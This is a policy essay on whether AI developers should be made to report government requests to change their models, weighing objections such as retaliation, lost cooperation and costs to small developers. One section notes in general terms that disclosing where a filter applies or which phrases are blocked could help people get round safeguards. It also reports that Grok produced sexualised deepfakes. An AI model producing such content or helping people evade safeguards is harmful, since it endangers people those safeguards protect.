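A government can punish a developer that embarrasses it. The Pentagon's records list Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for designating it a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the Pentagon's measures in March 2026. In August she ruled that the government could not impose penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

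In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed and upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. The case is therefore disputed evidence of retaliation for publicity, but the prospect of months in court might still deter a developer from publishing an official's letter.

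A legal duty would reduce this risk, because officials would have less reason to treat one company's report as an attack if every developer had to report on the same day. The U.S. Senate bill, as introduced, would also let AI providers submit complaints about coercion "without retaliation". The government would have to forward valid complaints to the agency's inspector general and senior members of Congress within 15 days. But this protection doesn't extend to a company's own transparency report, and the bill sets no specific penalty for retaliating.

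The reply is weaker for foreign governments, which may not care that another country's law required the disclosure. They can also shut a developer out of their market quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok after it produced sexualised deepfakes of women and children, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. A government willing to block a chatbot over deepfakes could also threaten to block one because its developer published the government's private demand.

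#### Officials who want publicity

Some officials make demands to attract attention. Evelyn Douek told Platformer that the legal theory behind the Missouri attorney general's letters was "performatively ridiculous". A transparency report could give such officials a permanent list of their demands, and they could send more letters just before each reporting deadline.

However, these officials can already issue press releases, and a table published months later is a poor substitute. The report would also show whether the company changed anything, which officials tend to leave out. An entry reading "no change made" would make it harder for an official to claim a victory. Developers could combine identical letters into one entry so that an official gained nothing by repeating a demand.

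Public demands can also lead to private contacts that deserve reporting. In 2021, after President Biden said platforms were "killing people" by failing to deal with disinformation, Facebook's Nick Clegg emailed the surgeon general. According to Álvarez Ugarte, Clegg was "keen to find a way to de-escalate and work together". Only the companies and officials knew about the conversations that followed the president's public remark.

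#### Lost cooperation

One argument against a duty to report is that it could delay or discourage helpful contact between officials and developers. An official who discovers that a model gives useful advice on making a weapon should be able to tell the developer immediately. If the official's department expects every contact to appear in a public report, its lawyers may want to approve the message first, or the official may decide not to send it. People who want to restrict jawboning accept that such contacts are valuable. *Jawboning Little Tech*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that they may help start-ups most, since start-ups have fewer dealings with officials.

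Senator Cantwell's uranium example is mainly about lawsuits, and a law could require reporting without allowing them. Even under the JAWBONE Act as introduced, the Justice Department would defend a sued employee who asked it to, and the government would pay any damages unless the employee had acted in a "willful and wanton manner". An entry showing that the Energy Department had asked for stronger refusals on uranium enrichment would not imply wrongdoing, and most officials could easily defend the request.

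Developers would need to delay disclosing some requests. If police warned a developer that a gang was using its model to write scam messages, publishing the request could alert the gang, so the developer should wait until the investigation ended. Exempting a whole subject, as the bill does with child sexual abuse material, would be riskier, because an official could apply that label to a request about something else. Developers could instead report the number of such requests without describing them, and an auditor could check that they were labeled correctly.

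A duty to report would probably still reduce cooperation somewhat. Officials who dislike paperwork may call less often, and nobody will be able to count the warnings they would otherwise have given.

#### Instructions for getting round protections

Even an entry without technical detail can help someone get around a safeguard. If a developer reports that it uses a filter in one country to block information about a dangerous laboratory method, a reader learns to try the model from another country or through another company's service. A list of blocked phrases would help that reader even more.

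The developer could give the blocked phrases and the location of the safeguard only to an auditor, since the public doesn't need those details to judge the request.

When a government asks for a filter that protects a ruler from criticism, disclosing the request may do good by helping people get around the filter. Developers would therefore have to treat these requests differently from ones that are dangerous to disclose, and they would be tempted to label embarrassing requests as dangerous. An auditor should review what they withhold.

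#### False reassurance

A report of "no government requests" can mislead readers more than no report would, because without a report they know they lack the information. The developer may have counted only court orders, as OpenAI's zero for the European Union shows. Shen and colleagues cite the related worry that "transparency-washing" gives an illusion of change while serving the interests of large technology companies.

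This is the hardest objection to answer for a report that contains only totals. The developer can reduce the danger by stating next to each number what it excludes, such as phone calls or requests handled under the developer's own guidelines. Even a report with little detail has one advantage over silence, because it commits the developer to a statement that an employee, auditor or court can later prove false, though this helps only if someone checks.

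#### States that forbid reporting

The governments that apply the most pressure are also likely to punish disclosure, so a developer's report might list 40 requests from Britain, 25 from Germany and none from China. Readers could conclude that Britain was the worst censor, and an authoritarian government could quote the report to defend itself. Developers based in authoritarian countries might publish nothing.

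Marking such countries as restricted would be less misleading than reporting zero requests, and outside tests could fill part of the gap. The results would still be lopsided, which makes the reports unsuitable for ranking countries and more useful for following one government's requests over time. Citizens of open societies also have the best chance of using the information, because they can question, sue or vote out the officials involved.

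#### The cost to small developers

A company with 20 employees may have no lawyer to log requests and no spare engineer to test their effects. Andreessen Horowitz argues that start-ups are also less able than large companies to fight a government's requests, and may have to comply. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in sparing them costs, but its argument about unequal power is plausible.

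That argument also counts against exempting small developers, since an exemption would hide pressure on the companies that find it hardest to resist. A lighter duty would make more sense. A small developer could record each request and how it responded, while a university or regulator tested any effect on the model. A developer that received no requests would have little to write. The duty might even help small developers resist, because an employee could tell an official that the company would have to report the request.

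### Supporters with different aims

Groups that disagree about much else support more disclosure about AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wants Congress to require the largest developers to publish detailed specifications of how their systems should behave. Its *AI Transparency* also calls for safety plans, test results, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The institute expects consumers to stop using models whose values they dislike, and plaintiffs to use the documents in court.

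The America First Policy Institute worries mainly that companies build left-wing values into their models. The Future of Free Speech, a research group that defends free expression, worries more about governments. Senator Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had made a false accusation, which the institute treats as evidence of ideological bias. Jacob Mchangama, who runs The Future of Free Speech, instead describes her demand that Google shut the model down as a "dangerous moment" for free expression.

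In remarks to Agence France-Presse republished by The Future of Free Speech, Mchangama favoured requiring companies to disclose whether a user is talking to a person or an AI. That label wouldn't reveal a government request, so his support for a duty to report such requests is only an inference. The Oversight Board, by contrast, explicitly wants developers to disclose government requests and how they responded, because it wants companies to resist demands that violate human rights.

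Suppose a federal agency asks a developer to make its chatbot less critical of the president, and the developer adds a guideline to its training. The America First Policy Institute's specification would have to include the new guideline but not the agency's request, because its list of disclosures doesn't include government requests. The Oversight Board would want the developer to publish the request and tell users about it. Mchangama would probably object to the request itself.

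The institute also wants the executive branch to use its purchasing rules to encourage vendors to disclose more, including the results of tests for "truth-seeking and ideological neutrality", the two principles in Trump's executive order. Vendors would want good scores, so a policy meant to expose hidden values could become a form of government influence.

Supporters of the JAWBONE Act are similarly varied. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026) includes endorsements from the Knight First Amendment Institute and the Protect The 1st Foundation, and Andreessen Horowitz also lists the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Tax Reform. Roll Call reported that NetChoice, a technology industry group, praised the bill for helping platforms defend their "right to make editorial decisions". The America First Policy Institute has nearly the opposite aim,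 since it wants to make companies reveal those decisions. A coalition that agrees on exposing officials' requests could easily split over whether developers must disclose their own choices.

### Who should carry the duty?

A duty on developers to report would cover requests from every government and connect each request to a change in the model. But developers depend on some of the governments they would report on, and they control the evidence of what they left out. Choosing an enforcer would also be difficult. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026, senators proposed having the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. If a similar law covered government requests, the FTC would have to judge whether companies had properly reported pressure from the FTC itself.

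Placing the duty to report on the government would spare small developers most of the cost and avoid many of the legal problems of compelling companies to speak. Andreessen Horowitz notes that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, and the Cato Institute have both proposed disclosure by officials. But a government can bind only its own officials, and it may not know what the developer did after receiving a request. It also has a motive to interpret the rules narrowly. Techdirt expects that the Trump administration would face many lawsuits if the JAWBONE Act became law, which would give its agencies little reason to report thoroughly.

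Álvarez Ugarte proposes record-keeping and regular disclosure for communications between companies and officials. Requiring both sides to report has a substantial advantage over requiring only one, because an auditor could compare their records and each side would risk exposure by the other. A dual duty would cost more, though, and the two sides would sometimes disagree about whether a conversation included a request. It would also fail when both wanted to keep a request secret. For most foreign requests, only the developer would report.

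### Comparing the main designs

A reporting system could rely on voluntary reports, mandatory counts, mandatory publication of the documents, or confidential reports to an auditor. The table gives a judgement of how serious each objection would be for each design.

| Objection | Voluntary reports | Mandatory counts | Published documents | Confidential reports to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
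| Retaliation | Serious | Minor | Moderate | Minor |
| Officials seeking publicity | Moderate | Minor | Serious | Minor |
| Lost cooperation | Minor | Minor | Serious | Moderate |
| Getting round protections | Minor | Minor | Serious | Minor |
| False reassurance | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Moderate |
| States that forbid reporting | Serious | Serious | Serious | Moderate |
| Cost to small developers | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Serious |

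Voluntary reports expose a company to retaliation because officials can see that it chose to publish. They do little harm to cooperation, mainly because the company can leave out whatever officials would dislike. Mandatory counts avoid most of the practical objections, but they reveal so little that they are the most likely to give false reassurance. Publishing documents gives testers and journalists the most information, but it also creates the most problems with dangerous details and confidential warnings.

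Confidential reporting addresses most of the objections fairly well but helps users the least. If an auditor learns that a ministry had a model retrained but isn't allowed to tell anyone, nobody outside can contest the change. The auditor would therefore need the power to publish at least a general finding when a developer gives in to an improper demand.

The auditor would also need to be independent of the company. A founding member of the Oversight Board acknowledges in Just Security that the Board's dependence on Meta's money is a vulnerability and that its policy recommendations are not binding. The commentary proposes an industry-wide fund for oversight bodies, which would choose their own members and make binding decisions. Such a body could order a developer to publish a withheld request, but it could not protect the developer's staff from prosecution in the country that made the request.
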